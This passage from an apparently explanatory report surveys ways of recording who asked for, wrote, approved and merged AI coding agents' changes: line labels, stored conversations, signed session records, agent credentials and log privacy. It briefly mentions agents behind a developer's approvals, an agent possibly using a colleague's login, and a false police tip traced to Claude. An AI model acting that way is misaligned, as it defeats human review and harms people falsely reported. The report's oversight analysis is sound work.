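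Labels like these show who wrote a line more precisely than any other remedy. They depend on the agent's software reporting its own edits, so Git AI could presumably attribute lines from an unsupported agent to the developer. They also don't show whether anybody checked the line.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft of a common format for such labels. For each range of lines, it records whether the contributor was a human, an AI, a mixture or unknown, and can link to the conversation behind the edit. It has no standard field for an approver. It leaves open the hardest parts, which are how to store the labels and what to do when someone rewrites history. The draft's rule for version numbers would reject the "0.1.0" in its own sample record. Google Jules, Cloudflare, Vercel and others support the format, according to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026). In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace*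 (2026) rated it "Assess" and reported early interest from teams.

### Storing the conversation with the code

*Software Is Made Between Commits* (2026), by the code editor company Zed, describes DeltaDB, a version control system that records every small edit between commits alongside the message that produced it. A reader can go from a line of code to the conversation behind it, or from an old message to the code as it was then. References point to the edit instead of a line number, so they still work after the line has moved.

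The stored messages give a fuller answer to who asked than a co-author's name does, because they preserve changes of mind. If the developer first asked for version 0.2.0 and then settled on 0.1.1, both messages would be there. Zed also suggests that colleagues ask the agent why the code looks as it does, but they should treat its reply as a guess and trust the stored messages more.

DeltaDB works with a team's existing Git repository, and colleagues who don't use DeltaDB see an ordinary Git history. That makes it easy to adopt, but an outsider with only the Git repository can't see the conversations. According to Zed's *Introducing Delta* (2026), conversations are private until a participant shares them. A company that relied on them in an investigation would need a rule about sharing them.

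### Signed records of how software was made

Companies that build software from many outside parts have ways to check where the parts came from. With in-toto, whoever carries out a step, such as building a program, signs a statement of what went in and what came out. Someone who installs the program can then check that the expected parties performed the expected steps. SLSA, a related set of requirements, uses the same format for records of how a program was built. A draft of its rules for source code requires two trusted people to agree to changes on protected branches, which is similar to what Bashi AI's approval rule was meant to achieve.

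These records don't connect a commit to the agent sessions behind it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed in-toto record that would make this connection. It contains a digest of the commit and of each session log. A digest is a short code calculated from a file, so altering the log later would change its digest. The record must also state which software ran the agent, how the work ended, and the owner, or accountable user. Listing the models, tools and reviewers is optional. A company could refuse to release any change that lacked the record.

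One record could in principle answer all five questions, apart from the final merge, but it is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its claims are true or complete. A signature also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record. In their example, Ada is both owner and reviewer. If the software entered her as reviewer because she had started the session, the signature would be valid even if she had never looked at the result.

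### Credentials that name the user and the agent

Most of the remedies so far help people who share a repository. A website such as Wikipedia needs to know who is behind an agent that arrives from outside. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a person give the agent a digital authorisation from which the website can verify three facts:

- the visitor is an AI agent
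- it acts for a particular person
- that person has permitted the action

Agents often use a person's login, so the website records only the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an access token, a digital pass, with separate fields for the user and the agent. If TomWikiAssist had needed such a pass to edit, Wikipedia could have blocked the agent and sent questions to its operator's account. The user field could contain a pseudonym, as long as the organisation that issued the pass could trace it to the user.

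The pass shows that the operator allowed a type of action, but not that they knew about a specific edit. Bryan Jacobs might have authorised TomWikiAssist to edit Wikipedia and only learned of its articles afterwards. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes AIP, a design that ties authority to particular calls. This would be better evidence of consent if a person approved each call, but nobody would do that for thousands of edits. In other designs, an intermediary keeps the credentials and performs the permitted action, so the agent has no credentials to reuse.

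Cursor already uses tokens that identify a single run of a cloud agent to outside services, according to Farrag and Saber. The tokens expire after five minutes, and other programs on the agent's virtual machine may also be able to obtain them. A token is sent with requests to other services but is not attached to commits. Cursor signs its cloud agents' commits, which shows that they came from Cursor but not whether a person or an agent wrote them.

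Standards for these credentials are still at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that the internet runs on. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply existing login standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. By September, an IETF working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own. Other proposals come from individuals and don't have the IETF's endorsement:

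- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, would link a user's intent to the permission given and the action taken.
- IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) includes evidence of the user's consent.
- Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combine a record of who produced each file with a record of the session.

In February, the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still seeking comments.

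### One edit, field by field

Suppose Priya assigns Copilot an issue that says "Prepare release 0.1.1". Copilot changes one line and opens a pull request. The project requires one approval, which GitHub won't accept from Priya because she assigned the task. Her colleague Tom approves the change, and Priya merges it.

| Question | Field | On GitHub today | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Person | Priya, as co-author | Priya, also in a pass that names her and Copilot |
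| | Request | The issue, and the prompt in the session log | The same, with a signed digest of the log |
| Who wrote it? | Author | Copilot, with a "Verified" signature | Copilot, with the model and its version |
| | Changed line | Readers trace it to the commit | A label that links the line to the session |
| Whose account? | Pull request | Copilot's, marked as an agent's in the audit log | The same, in a copy the company can keep past 180 days |
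| Who checked it? | Approval | Tom's account, the time and the exact version | The same, through an account that no agent can use |
| | What Tom saw | No field | A frozen copy of the evidence |
| | What Tom read | No field | No field |
| Who decided? | Merge | Priya's account and the time | The same, with any session or script that carried it out |
| | Reason | A comment, if Tom or Priya writes one | The same |

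Today's record is quite good on who asked and who wrote the line, because Copilot has its own account and links to its log, but it is much weaker on the approval. The third column would be the same if an agent had used Tom's login. The remedies would close that gap, but they wouldn't show whether Tom had compared the new number with the release plan. A comment such as "Checked against the release plan" from Tom's protected account would give a later reader more information than most of the new fields.

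### Private data and the fear of disclosure

Complete logs can contain secrets. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 coding sessions and found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of them. Much of this text was repeated, and the 208 most certain matches came from only five distinct keys, but one working key can be enough to give a thief access. A company that stores every log for years has to protect all of them.

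Khan and K S built a log that leaves out the content of prompts, commands and files. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering one breaks the chain of codes after it. The log takes up a fifth as much space as the original transcripts. It can show whether tests ran after the agent's last edit, and Khan and K S estimate that 23.4 per cent of the periods in which an agent edited code ended without such an independent check. But the log can't show what Priya asked for, because the software discarded her prompt to protect her.

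Deciding who can see session logs is also difficult. Anyone with access to a repository can view its Copilot cloud sessions by default. Visual Studio Code treats a session uploaded from a developer's own computer as belonging to that developer. Turning on uploads gives administrators no access to these sessions, according to VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history*. VS Code also filters out passwords and keys before uploading, according to its *Query session history with chronicle*. Denying administrators access protects developers from surveillance, but an employer investigating a fault would have to ask the developer for the log.

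Customers may want a company to delete logs that auditors want it to keep. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a Cursor customer asks how long the company keeps cloud sessions that may include clients' private data. The customer had found a way to archive sessions but not to delete them. A company could keep a digest of a log and delete the log itself after a fixed period. It could then use the digest to check a surviving copy, but if no copy survived, the digest could not explain what had happened.

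Developers may also hide an agent's role if they expect colleagues to think less of the work. The evidence is anecdotal, such as VelvetShark's instructions for removing Claude's signature. If maintainers reject labelled changes without reading them, they penalize honest contributors and teach others to remove the label. Companies can reduce this problem with automatic labels because they can control their developers' tools, but open-source projects can't control what contributors run on their own computers.

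### What is in use, and what anyone has tested

| Remedy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts for agents | In use by some tools |
| Approvals that only people can give | Possible on GitHub; Bashi AI plans to adopt them |
| Links to session logs | In use for Copilot |
| Labels on lines | Git AI is available; Agent Trace is a draft |
| DeltaDB | Private beta since 12 August |
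| Signed records of agent sessions | Proposal built on existing formats |
| Credentials that name user and agent | Partial products and draft standards |

Two cases show that session logs can establish who acted. Transcripts revealed the agents behind Manji's approvals and connected the false police tip to Claude. In both cases, the operator held the logs and chose to check them. Neither case shows that an outsider with a complaint would be able to find out who acted.

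There is much less evidence that any of these remedies improves accountability. Manji's checklist for other teams has eight items, but Bashi AI had only one fully in place during the study, a rule that its merge tools must read the result of the required test. Kainan and Hershman don't report on their system in operation. Khan and K S measured how much space their log takes and whether it detects tampering, but not whether anyone used it to question a developer. A more useful trial would take changes that later caused a fault, give some investigators the fuller record and others only GitHub's history, and compare how often each group found the person who had made the decision and could explain it.
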